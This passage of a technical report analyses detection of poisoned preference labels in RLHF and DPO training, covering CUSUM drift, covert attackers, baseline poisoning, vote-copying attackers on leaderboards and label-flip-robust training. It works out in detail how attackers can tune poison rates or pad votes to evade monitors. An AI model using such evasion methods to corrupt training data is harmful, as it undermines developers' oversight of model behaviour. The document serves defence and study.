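The obvious remedy is to keep updating the baseline. The exponentially weighted moving average described earlier can do this if each new label gets a weight of $1/M$, where a larger $M$ means a longer memory. If the true rate rises steadily by $s$ per label, this baseline eventually lags it by about $sM$. A plain average of the last $M$ labels lags by half as much, $sM/2$.

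With $M$ = 50,000, or five days of labels, the exponential average would lag Arena's drift by only 0.28 points. This lag still shortens the average run length to about 46,000 labels, but raising the threshold from 4.9 to 5.9 restores it. A sudden two-point rise remains easy to catch, because the baseline takes about 35,000 labels to absorb half of it.

The baseline also adapts to gradual poisoning. The detector's sum trends upward only when the baseline lags the rate by more than one point, which requires the rate to rise by more than one point per 50,000 labels. Without noise, an attacker could stay just below that slope and raise the rate by nearly six points over 300,000 labels, or one month, without setting off an alarm.

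Noise would probably expose an attack that fast. At a lag of nearly one point, chance alone sets off an alarm about every 9,000 labels with the original threshold, and staff should notice such a cluster of alarms. A patient attacker would do better to move the rate no faster than honest drift does, because the company has already adjusted its threshold to tolerate that speed.

The same applies to the agreement rate. If the attacker always votes against the response that the reward model scores highest, they must slowly raise the poison fraction to 2.4% to lower agreement by 1.71 points in a month. By then, the latest 100,000 labels would contain about 2,000 poisoned ones, four times as many as a trigger attack on DPO needs.

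No choice of $M$ avoids the problem.

| $M$ | Lag behind Arena's drift | Steepest attack that gives the sum no upward trend | Labels until the baseline absorbs half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.03 points | 61 points a month | 3,500 |
| 50,000 | 0.28 points | 6 points a month | 35,000 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points a month | 139,000 |

The detector would usually miss even a sudden two-point rise with the shortest memory, because the baseline catches up before enough evidence accumulates. With the longest memory, Arena's honest drift is enough to make the sum climb. A memory of about 50,000 is a reasonable compromise at this label rate, but it protects only against sudden attacks. The company could also run a second detector with a fixed baseline and treat its alarms as a reason to look for drift.

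Training methods can adapt to drift in a similar way. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) cites a method by Son and colleagues that gives older preference samples exponentially less weight. If the weights decayed with the same 50,000-label memory, the most recent day would carry 18% of the total weight, compared with 10% if the company weighted the last ten days equally. The model would adapt faster to changes in honest users' preferences, but the first day of an attack would have nearly twice the influence.

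### Asking for comparisons

The steady share for Arena's stronger models suggests that comparative labels drift less than absolute ones. With a standard error of 0.13, the true trend could still be up to about 0.26 points a month. At that speed, the share would take nearly four months to move one point, compared with 18 days for "both are bad".

Four months may be optimistic. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, although few people were voting then and the site had only a small set of early models. A pooled share can also hide pairs that move in opposite directions.

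A company that collects scores can turn them into comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with the running scores that people give a learning agent to guide it in real time. People's scoring standards shift over a session but stay fairly constant for a few seconds, so the method compares scores only if they fall within a window of ten consecutive scores, about five seconds. It ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Drift on Arena is slower, so it should be enough to compare answers that the same person rated on the same day.

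The drawback of comparisons is that they don't show whether either answer was any good. A company that dropped the "both are bad" button would no longer notice when users had become dissatisfied with everything it offered. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking raters for a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability, which takes slightly longer. The company could then train on the choice and track the verdict.

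### Reference pairs

If all raters become harsher together, the company can measure the change on some items and subtract it from the rest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on the 18 fixed models with the most votes. Seventeen seemed to be getting worse, with "both are bad" rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month. A fixed baseline could then last about five months before the remaining drift reached the halfway mark.

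Arena's models still answered new prompts all the time, whereas a reference pair fixes the prompt and both answers, so only the rater can change. The company mixes these pairs into ordinary work and tracks how raters judge them. Pairs that divide people are the most useful, because nearly everyone will keep judging an obvious pair the same way even after standards have moved.

Divisive pairs are also noisier. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six cases came up twice in every session, for three to five sessions, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people repeated only 68% of their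 choices after three days, left the "slightly better" comparisons out of its later tests because they were too inconsistent. A company that dropped such pairs from its reference set would reduce noise but might lose the pairs on which drift appears first.

Two small studies show how many repeated items it takes to measure a change in raters' standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea. Between rounds, the study team tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the first ratings, and the new selection seemed to do better. The improvement disappeared once the team subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea, which had gone up by 0.44 points out of 10. But the 95% interval for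 that change ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so standards may not have moved at all. With only one reference item per person, the correction was about as uncertain as the effect it was correcting.

For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying, with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator labelled the first and second batches on different days, and the share of 2026 items they marked "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. On the repeats, that annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none back, which is too few to confirm a shift.

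In the example stream, measuring a 70% agreement rate on reference pairs with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 8,400 labels. Spread over a month, that is 280 a day, or 3% of all labels. These labels add little to training because the company already has plenty on those pairs.

Reference pairs work best against an attacker with a narrow aim, who can label them honestly and still pursue that aim. Drift then affects all the labels, while the attack affects only those outside the reference set. An attacker who flips labels at random affects both sets equally, so subtracting the change on the reference pairs would remove the attack along with the drift. If the company updates this correction only once a month, the main detector should still catch a sudden random attack before the next update, but the correction would hide a slow one.

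The pairs also have to stay in use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 models that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing to voters without announcing it, in addition to the 47 it officially listed as retired. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change in the type of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the final ranking. If a reference disappears while the prompts are changing, the company can't compare its old verdicts with new ones.

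### A trusted panel

The company could detect random flips by hiring a small panel of honest people, whose accounts an attacker can't easily reach, to judge a random sample of the pairs that ordinary raters have judged. For each pair, the company adds 1 if the ordinary rater chose the reward model's favourite and subtracts 1 if the panel member did. The average is zero as long as both groups have the same tastes, even if those tastes change or the pairs become harder. If an attacker flips 5% of the ordinary labels at random, the average drops to −0.02.

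This protection requires many jointly rated pairs. If two honest people agree on 75% of pairs, each jointly rated pair provides about as much evidence as one label does in the ordinary CUSUM. With one false alarm every ten days, a panel that judged 500 pairs a day would take about 2.7 days to detect the attack, and about 1,350 poisoned labels would have arrived by then. To detect it within a day and stay near the budget of 500 poisoned labels, the panel would have to judge about 3,000 pairs a day, or 30% of the stream.

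Monitoring how often the two groups agree would need only about half as many pairs. But agreement also falls when the answers become harder to tell apart, so this method would react to one of the most common kinds of honest drift.

The panel must also drift at the same rate as everyone else, and Arena's data give some reason to doubt that it would. Returning voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, while newcomers' first votes became harsher by only 1.25 points per month of arrival. If a permanent panel behaved like the returning voters and most ordinary raters were newcomers, their "both are bad" rates could diverge by one point in about seven weeks. Regularly replacing some panel members would help. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a panel against poisoned labels, so these figures come only from calculation.

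A smaller panel still makes sense as a second check. It could normally judge 100 pairs a day, and several thousand after another detector raises an alarm, when the company urgently needs to know whether honest people have changed their minds too.

### Adjusting for changes the company can see

Some causes of drift can be measured without the labels. For example, a company knows which language each prompt is in, so it can give each language its own baseline. Suppose people choose the response the frozen model ranks first on 60% of Chinese prompts and 70% of the others. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of Chinese prompts, like the one on Arena, would lower the overall agreement rate by one point but leave the rate for each group unchanged. The calibration CUSUM makes the same kind of adjustment using the reward model's predictions. Neither method helps when people start to judge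 the same kind of prompt differently than before, which is why adjusting for prompts on Arena removed so little of the trend.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, automate the adjustment with a method called a weighted conformal martingale. For preference labels, it could work like this:

1. Each label gets a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability that the frozen reward model gave to the chosen answer.
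2. The detector calculates what share of past labels were at least as strange. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. An imaginary gambler bets that the shares will not be spread evenly, as in an e-detector. The gambler's wealth grows only if new labels keep turning out stranger, or less strange, than they should.
4. When the mix of prompts changes, the detector reweights the past labels to match. If Chinese prompts rise from 6% to 16%, each past label on a Chinese prompt counts about 2.7 times as much, and each of the others slightly less.

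A second, unweighted detector monitors only the prompts and starts the reweighting when it finds a change. Together, the two detectors also give a rough indication of what changed. If only the main detector raises an alarm, people are probably judging the same prompts differently. If both do, the prompts may have changed too much for reweighting to work, for instance because users have started asking about something new.

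In one test on medical survey data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 records without making the model's predictions worse. On average over 200 runs, the unweighted version raised needless alarms, while the weighted one adapted. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted version with a Shiryaev-Roberts alarm detected it after an average of 102 to 156 records on three datasets, with an average run length of at least 20,000. A 5% poisoning attack would be much subtler than those changes. The run-length guarantee also holds only if the detector estimates the new mix correctly.

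This method works well for a company whose prompts change. It doesn't help when standards rise, because the detector is designed to alarm whenever people choose differently between the same answers to the same prompts. Labels also keep joining the comparison set until the reweighting starts, so the detector could already be treating labels from an earlier, slow attack as normal.

### Restarting after announced changes

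When a company redesigns its voting page or rewrites its instructions, it can discard the old baseline and measure a new one. In the worked stream, measuring a new baseline takes at least a day of labels, and the detector is effectively off during that time. With a baseline measured from only 10,000 labels, the detector would then take about 6,600 labels to catch a fall to 68%, compared with 3,830 if the baseline were known exactly.

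Restarting the baseline after every small change would waste too much data. Programmers changed the code of Arena's voting page 56 times in the period that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, or once every eight or nine days. Leaving out three days on each side of every change would have discarded 36% of the votes. Only eleven of the changes were large, and the jumps in "both are bad" votes around those were no bigger than at randomly chosen dates. The drift also continued between changes, so restarts wouldn't have removed it.

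A gradual rollout is better where possible. If half the raters keep the old page for a few days, their baseline still applies, and the company can measure the new page's effect by comparing the two groups.

Restarting the detector automatically after every detected change would be a mistake. Yoshizawa (2022), in *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts*, shows that a popular detector, which estimates how long ago the last change happened, becomes less sensitive as the data move further from their starting level. In one example, the average rose by ten units after every ten readings, and the later jumps were harder to detect. Yoshizawa fixes this by having the detector discard all data from before each change it finds. In human-feedback data, the same rule would make an attack the new baseline as soon as it was detected. The company should restart the detector only for changes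 it made itself, or after someone has investigated the alarm.

### Detectors for gradual change

A detector can also model a change as gradual instead of sudden. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, argues that ordinary methods that estimate the baseline while monitoring can absorb the start of a slow change into that baseline, so later data doesn't look unusual. Browne's detector keeps thousands of candidate histories, each of which treats the process as either steady or changing at some speed. It drops the histories that fit new data poorly and copies those that fit well. On simulated data and recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures, it could detect gradual changes faster and more accurately than methods that assume sudden ones.

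The user has to supply a range of plausible speeds for each type of change. This could help a company that has measured its honest drift, because it could define one type for drift and another for attacks. Suppose an attacker always votes against the favourite, and the attacker's share of all votes starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point a day. The agreement rate then falls by 0.35 points a day, about six times as fast as Arena's drift.

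In the worked stream, however, the difference between these two speeds reaches three standard errors only after six or seven days, when about 1,000 poisoned labels have arrived. A plain CUSUM with a fixed baseline would usually raise an alarm within about four days, before the 500-label budget ran out, but it wouldn't show which kind of change had caused the alarm. If an attacker moved at the same speed as honest drift, this method couldn't tell the two apart.

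### Honest changes that match an attack exactly

Some honest changes in opinion produce the same distribution of labels as poisoning. After poisoning begins, the labels follow the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon Q$. If honest people change their minds and their new distribution equals that mixture, every statistic calculated from the labels behaves identically in both cases, so neither more data nor a better detector can tell them apart.

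Arena's drift comes close to an example. Suppose nobody's standards had risen, but a growing group of voters had pressed "both are bad" every time. To raise the share of "both are bad" votes on the fourteen long-running pairs from 15.5% to 23.3%, the group would have to cast 9.2% of all votes. The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes would stay the same, as it did in 2024. Ties would fall by about 0.4 points a month, which is within the margin of error of Chen, Zheng and Zhu's measurement. The main argument against this explanation is that the rise appeared among thousands of returning voters, but that evidence comes from the voters' addresses and histories, not from the votes.

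A real change of opinion can also look like poisoning, as can the arrival of a new group of users with different tastes. If a company becomes involved in a scandal, for example, honest users may suddenly prefer answers that criticise it, and a rival's paid voters would submit the same labels. Even following the same people over time doesn't reliably show why their labels changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants had begun to weigh fewer factors, while others seemed to answer more randomly, and concluded that choices alone are a poor guide to why someone's preferences have changed.

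A company can usually identify drift from new prompts, a new interface or harder comparisons, because it has the prompts, the release dates and the answers. But to identify changes in standards, opinions or the population of raters, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a trusted panel, account records or the news. On 7 August 2024, Arena's traffic rose from about 5,800 votes a day to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped at the same time. The public log doesn't record the cause, which could have been a wave of curious newcomers or a script.

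## Attackers who know they are being watched

The earlier calculations assumed attacks of a fixed strength, chosen without regard to the detector. An attacker who expects a detector can poison a smaller share of the labels and go undetected for longer. Below a certain share, the extra time no longer makes up for the lower rate of poisoning. The number of poisoned labels that get through before the alarm therefore has a maximum, which a company can calculate in advance.

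### The covert adversary

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an attacker who knows the detector's average run length $\gamma$ and chooses the size of the change based on it. The idea comes from covert communication, where a radio sender tries to hide a transmission from a listener. Before the attack, the signal is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement with no trend. When the attack begins, the attacker adds a steady drift $\mu$. The detector is a CUSUM designed for a known $\mu$, with an average run length of exactly $\gamma$.

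In this model, the earlier approximations for CUSUM's run length and delay are exact, with both KL divergences equal to $\mu^2/2$. The classical result that delay grows with $\ln\gamma$ assumes that $\mu$ stays the same as $\gamma$ grows. If the attacker instead uses a smaller drift against a larger $\gamma$, the delay depends on how fast the drift shrinks:

$$\text{delay} \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{\mu^2}\,\ln(\gamma\mu^2) & \text{if } \gamma\mu^2 \text{ grows without limit} \\[1.5ex] c\,\gamma & \text{if } \gamma\mu^2 \text{ settles at a positive constant} \\[1ex] \gamma & \text{if } \gamma\mu^2 \text{ shrinks to zero} \end{cases}$$

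$c$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.56 when $\mu = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. Ramtin and colleagues call the attacker covert when the delay is proportional to $\gamma$. The detector is then nearly useless, because it takes about as long to detect an attack as to raise a false alarm.

Staying covert limits the damage an attacker can do. In this model, damage is the drift multiplied by the mean delay, which gives the attacker's cumulative effect on the signal before the alarm. A strong drift triggers the alarm quickly, and a very weak one does little damage even though it lasts for about $\gamma$. Damage peaks at order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, when the drift is of order $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

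Labels arrive one at a time, a case Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) cover in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They assume independent observations, a known distribution before the onset, and a single fixed distribution after it, which the attacker picks knowing $\gamma$. The sum now jumps past its threshold instead of just touching it, so the formulas are no longer exact. As the two distributions get closer, the jump becomes negligible and the formulas become exact in the limit. The proof covers data that can take only a few values, such as matches and mismatches.

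Damage in the discrete model is the mean delay multiplied by $g(D)$, where $D$ is the KL divergence and $g$ is an increasing function with $g(0) = 0$. If $g$ is the square root, damage again peaks at order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, when $\gamma D$ is of order one. For yes-or-no labels, $\sqrt{D}$ is nearly proportional to the fall in the agreement rate, and so to the poison fraction. Damage is then nearly proportional to the number of poisoned labels.

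A simple count of poisoned labels doesn't suit every attack. If harm were proportional to $D$, strong attacks would be the most damaging under the same formulas. *PoisonBench* gives some reason to expect this for triggers, since its formula for one model predicted almost no effect below 1% poison. A covert attacker might get many labels into such a model's training data without changing the model much.

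### Counting poisoned labels before the alarm

Suppose an attacker on the stream in the worked example flips only labels that would have matched, lowering the agreement rate from 70% to $70\% - \varepsilon$. The earlier CUSUM approximations give the threshold $h$ and the delay at $\gamma$ = 100,000. Multiplying the delay by $\varepsilon$ gives the expected number of poisoned labels.

At a poison fraction of 0.5%, both KL divergences are about 0.000059, so $\gamma$ times the divergence is 5.9 and $h$ is 2.21. The delay is about 22,300 labels, of which 111 are poisoned. The last column repeats the calculation for random flips, which lower the agreement rate by only $0.4\,\varepsilon$.

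| Poison fraction | Threshold, flips of matches | Delay, flips of matches | Poisoned labels, flips of matches | Poisoned labels, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.35 | 925 | 46 | 191 |
| 2% | 4.59 | 3,830 | 76 | 263 |
| 1% | 3.33 | 10,000 | 100 | 276 |
| 0.5% | 2.21 | 22,300 | 111 | 236 |
| 0.1% | 0.62 | 66,000 | 66 | 84 |

Cutting the first attack from 5% to 0.5% makes it last 24 times as long, but only 2.4 times as many poisoned labels get through. If each percentage point of poison lowers the agreement rate by $k$ points, the maximum is approximately

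$$\frac{0.54\,\sqrt{2a(1-a)\,\gamma}}{k} = \frac{111}{k}$$

where $a$ is the honest agreement rate of 70%. Flips of matches have a $k$ of 1 and peak at a poison fraction of about 0.48%. Random flips have a $k$ of 0.4, so they peak at 278 labels and a fraction of 1.2%. Votes that always go against the favourite peak at 159.

These totals compare quite well with the budget of 500 poisoned labels for a trigger attack on DPO. If the absolute count matters and the limit is 212, flips of matches stay within it, but random flips exceed it at every fraction in the table from 0.5% to 2%. Flips on near-ties are much worse and, with a $k$ of 0.04, could reach about 2,800 labels if the stream contains enough near-ties for the attacker to flip 12% of all labels.

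Keeping $\gamma$ secret would help little, because the peak is so flat. An attacker who guesses $\gamma$ wrong by a factor of four still gets about 100 flips of matches through. Raising $\gamma$ to reduce false alarms helps the attacker. Setting $\gamma$ to 2.8 million, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in thirty days to 10%, would raise the peaks to about 590 flips of matches or 1,470 random flips.

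All these figures assume the defender's best case, with a known baseline, independent labels and a detector tuned to the exact shift. Without exact tuning, the defender does modestly worse. A single CUSUM tuned for a fall to 68% would let through at most about 140 flips of matches or 350 random flips. Correlation between labels does more harm. If labels come in the runs of 50 described earlier, the best-case peaks rise by a factor of $\sqrt{3.45}$, to about 207 and 517.

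The least realistic assumption is that the baseline agreement rate is known. The most productive covert attack lowers the rate by about 0.48 points, while a baseline measured from 10,000 labels has a standard error of 0.46 points. Even without an attack, the rate can drift that far within weeks.

Staff also have to believe the alarm. A detector tuned for a 0.5% attack on matches would alarm about every 22,300 labels during one, instead of every 100,000, so a run of alarms would look suspicious. During a 0.1% attack, it would alarm every 66,000 labels, which is hard to tell from chance. If staff dismiss an alarm and restart the detector, the attacker gets the same allowance again. But at 0.1%, a company that trains on its latest 100,000 labels would have only about 100 poisoned ones in the set at any time, well within the budget.

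### Voters who copy the public ranking

Attackers can also hide by voting like everyone else when a vote doesn't affect their aim. Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, using a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from voters, but a simple text classifier could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. The researchers added votes to records of about 1.7 million real ones, voting for or against one model whenever the simulated attacker believed it had appeared.

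Roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five took fewer than 1,000. The hardest of the eight took 3,125, because the model involved already had 77,509 votes. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and the lowest one tested rose four places with 381 votes.

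Those 696 votes are about 0.04% of all recorded votes, far too few for a pooled detector to pick up. But the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because the chosen model seldom came up. A site that records prompts as well as votes could look for people who submit many prompts but rarely vote.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a site could identify the attacker from the votes themselves. The site first estimates from past votes how likely an honest user is to make each choice. For a user with votes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it then calculates

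$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{honest voter})$$

A high $T$ means the votes are surprising. The site simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a $T$ at least as high. Even if the probabilities are right, this flags about 1% of honest users, or 900 of the 90,000 that Arena had by early 2024.

The test caught naive attackers, who voted for their model whenever it appeared and otherwise picked a winner at random. Their random votes stood out because ordinary users favour the stronger model. An attacker who instead used the public leaderboard to choose between the other models easily avoided detection.

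The proposed remedy is for the leaderboard site to add random noise to the ratings it publishes and keep the true ones private. Attackers who copy the published ratings then cast votes that fit the noisy ratings better than the true ones. The site can measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a user's votes under the noisy ratings divided by their probability under the true ones.

Adding more noise to the published rankings made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true places, which makes the leaderboard less useful to honest readers. The noise also works only against attackers who copy those rankings. Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire many people to cast legitimate votes, and no test of voting patterns would find them.

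The researchers therefore put more weight on raising the attacker's costs. Without defences, the main expense was about $440 to build the classifier. Requiring logins and limiting each account forces an attacker to obtain many accounts, though fresh accounts can also defeat a check on individual users. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

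A company that trains on feedback can keep its frozen reward model private so that attackers have no published ranking to copy. This offers limited protection, because an attacker who honestly judges the pairs they aren't poisoning will match the model on those pairs about as often as everyone else does.

### Attacks that leave the statistic unchanged

An attacker can cancel the effect of harmful votes by adding honest-looking ones. If every harmful vote is a mismatch, adding 70 agreeing votes for every 30 harmful ones keeps the pooled agreement rate at 70%, however long the attack lasts. Hiding the 500 flattering votes in the earlier topic attack would take about 1,170 agreeing votes. No choice of threshold helps, and the $\sqrt{\gamma}$ limit no longer applies because $k$ is zero.

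The extra votes do not hide the rise in the flattering answer's win share on the topic itself. They also more than triple the number of votes the attacker has to supply, which makes the accounts involved easier to notice. Each further statistic the company tracks is another number the attacker has to keep normal. A company should therefore keep its list of watched subjects and its known-answer questions secret, which matters much more than hiding the $\gamma$ of its detectors.

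### Poisoning the baseline

A more patient attacker starts before monitoring begins. Suppose the attacker flips 2.5% of labels at random while the company measures its baseline, so the company records the honest agreement rate as 69% instead of 70%. If the attack continues at that level, there is no change to detect. If the attacker later doubles the share of flipped labels to 5%, the effect is the same as when the company underestimates the baseline by a point, and about 570 poisoned labels arrive before the alarm.

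Research on defences often assumes that attackers can't alter the data used to set up a filter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses filters that reject unusual training examples before a classifier learns from them, when the attacker knows the filter's exact rule. For a filter that measures distance from the average example of each class, the paper proves that a tight enough limit prevents the attacker from reaching some targets, however many examples they add. With a loose limit, a simple attack can succeed quickly. But the defender computes those averages from a clean initial dataset, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can shift them.

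Wang and colleagues also found that the filters worked well when the classes were easy to tell apart and less well when they overlapped. Preference labels look more like overlapping classes, since honest people often disagree about which answer is better.

With a longer baseline, the attacker has to flip more labels. Shifting a baseline of 10,000 labels by one percentage point takes 250 random flips, and shifting one of 100,000 takes 2,500. The company can also compare the baseline with labels from a trusted panel, or with known-answer questions whose honest accuracy it measured separately. A second CUSUM for rises in agreement would help if the attacker stops once the baseline is complete, because the rate would then climb from 69% to 70%. Detecting that rise takes about 10,000 labels. A baseline that updates itself is vulnerable to a slow ramp, a gradual version of the same attack.

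### Training that tolerates poisoned labels

Because a detector can miss an attack in all these ways, a company may prefer a training method that limits the harm from poisoned labels whether or not anyone notices them. Such a method works without knowing when the poisoning began, so an attacker gains nothing from careful timing. It can also protect a model from poison that arrived before monitoring began.

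*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, develops a defence for DPO. In the simplified models it analyses, flipping a given pair's label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whose length doesn't depend on which answer won. The company can therefore rank all pairs by how much a flip would matter without knowing which labels an attacker flipped. Trim-K removes the $K$ top-ranked pairs, and a softer version gives them less weight. The company has to choose $K$, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels.

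The guarantee bounds how far $K$ flips can push the gradient away from ordinary training on clean data. It doesn't show that trimming helps, because the general bound is never smaller than the one the same reasoning gives for plain DPO. Removing pairs changes the model even without an attack, and the bound has to include that change.

The main experiments flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training labels, or 30%, and used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker instead chose flips to steer the model toward a particular target, trimming alone raised the distance from 0.289 to 0.335. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model lowered it to 0.118, but the penalty alone gave 0.130.

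Another test varied the size of the targeted attack on three smaller datasets. Each cell gives the distance for plain DPO, then the distance with trimming and the penalty.

| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
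| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

Against a 5% attack, the defence did more harm than the attack itself. It gave a net benefit on all three datasets only at 20% and above. A detector would easily catch an attack that large. In the worked stream, 20% random flips would set off a CUSUM tuned for them after about 430 labels, or roughly an hour. So this defence, as tested, helps most against attacks that a detector would stop almost at once, unless the poison is already in an old dataset. The distances measure change from a clean model, not answer quality, so the defence could still be worth using against an attack that causes a small but harmful change.

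In their work on online RLHF, Yang and colleagues take a different approach. Their learner compares each new action with a fixed reference $m$ times and records the share of comparisons it wins, $\bar{o}$. If the attacker can change at most $C$ of those results, the defence replaces the share with

$$\bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar{o})$$

This raises low shares the most, since an attacker may have pushed them down, but it keeps the actions in the same order. The learner then doesn't give up too soon on a good action that the attacker has made look bad. The company must know $C$, and Yang and colleagues point out that no defence can work if the attacker can change any number of results.

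In a simulated grid world, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time during an attack, the same as an undefended learner that wasn't attacked. But the attack was tiny. The settings imply about eight trillion comparisons for each action, and the attacker could change fewer than one in a million of them. The theory needs similarly extreme proportions under those settings. A company with a handful of labels on each pair of answers can't rely on this defense.

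Both methods need a limit on the number of poisoned labels but don't provide one. A detector can help set it. If the worst random-flip attack gets about 278 labels through on average, the company could set $K$ to perhaps 1,000 to allow for long delays and imperfect assumptions. That would trim only 1% of a training set of 100,000 labels. The company would still need separate measurements for topics and near-ties, because an attack that barely moves the agreement rate could exceed any $K$ chosen this way.

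## After an alarm: dating the onset and deciding what to discard

Most alarms will be false. With one false alarm every ten days, a company attacked twice a year would see about 36 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in twenty would be real. The first response should therefore take little effort and be easy to undo. The company can stop training on new labels, keep collecting them, and work out when the agreement rate fell.

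### The last time the sum stood at zero

CUSUM's own record supplies an estimate of the onset. If the alarm comes at label $\tau$, the standard rule picks the label after the sum's last zero:

$$\hat\nu = 1 + \max\{t < \tau : S_t = 0\}$$

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) use this rule to find the start of an adversarial suffix, which is text an attacker adds to a prompt to make a model break its safety rules.

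The invented trace below follows a single rater using the earlier count, which goes up for a mismatch (+) and down for a match (−). The threshold is 5 instead of 12 to keep the trace short. The rater starts reversing labels at label 7.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | + |
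| Count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The count was last zero at label 5, so the estimated onset is label 6. This is one label early because an honest mismatch came just before the attack.

If the company knows both the honest and attack distributions, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the onset that makes the recorded labels most probable. If the attack began at label $k$, the labels before $k$ have their honest probabilities and the rest have their attack probabilities. The log-likelihood is then higher than for an entirely honest stream by $z_k + \dots + z_\tau$. CUSUM keeps the largest such total, which starts just after the last zero.

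The best-fitting onset date may fit the labels only slightly better than other dates. In the trace, the labels are 7/3 times as probable with an onset at label 6 as with the true onset at label 7. Onsets at labels 1, 3, 5 and 9 fit exactly as well as the true one.

### How far off the date can be

To choose between two possible onsets, the company can use only the labels between them, since both dates imply the same probabilities for all the others. If the dates are $m$ labels apart, those labels provide about $mD$ of evidence, where $D$ is the KL divergence. The error in the estimated onset is therefore proportional to $1/D$, and for small shifts it averages about $1.5/D$ labels.

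| | Fall to 65% | Fall to 68% |
|---|---|---|
| $1/D$ | 175 labels | 1,070 labels |
| Average error | About 260 labels | About 1,500 labels |
| One estimate in ten is off by more than | About 650 labels | About 3,500 labels |

Waiting for more labels barely improves the estimated date, because they all arrive after both candidate dates, but a more informative measurement improves it a lot. If one of 100 raters reverses every label, the pooled rate falls only to 69.6%, and the estimated date could be wrong by tens of thousands of labels. In that rater's stream, $1/D$ is about three labels, so the company can date the change to within an hour or so. It should therefore estimate the onset again from a suspect source's labels once it has found one.

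Measuring the fall from the labels since the CUSUM was last at zero also makes it look too large, because the alarm goes off when mismatches happen to be common. If a CUSUM tuned for 68% raises an alarm 2,000 labels after it was last at zero, the agreement rate over those labels is about 66.6%, even if the true rate is 68%.

### A range of possible dates

A confidence set gives all the onset dates that fit the labels reasonably well. In *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) require a 90% set to contain the true onset in 90% of the cases where the alarm comes at or after the onset. They prove that 90% coverage across all cases is impossible for a detector with a finite average run length. Such a detector eventually raises a false alarm, and if it does so before the onset, the true date is still in the future and can't be in a set of past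 dates.

In one of their simulations, the sets contained the onset in 90% of the runs with a true alarm but in only 55% of all runs, because about 40% of the runs had already ended in a false alarm.

For known distributions, their general method has a simple form in terms of CUSUM. It keeps a candidate onset $t$ if both of these hold:

1. The CUSUM sum just before $t$ was below a limit $c$. Otherwise, the attack had probably begun earlier.
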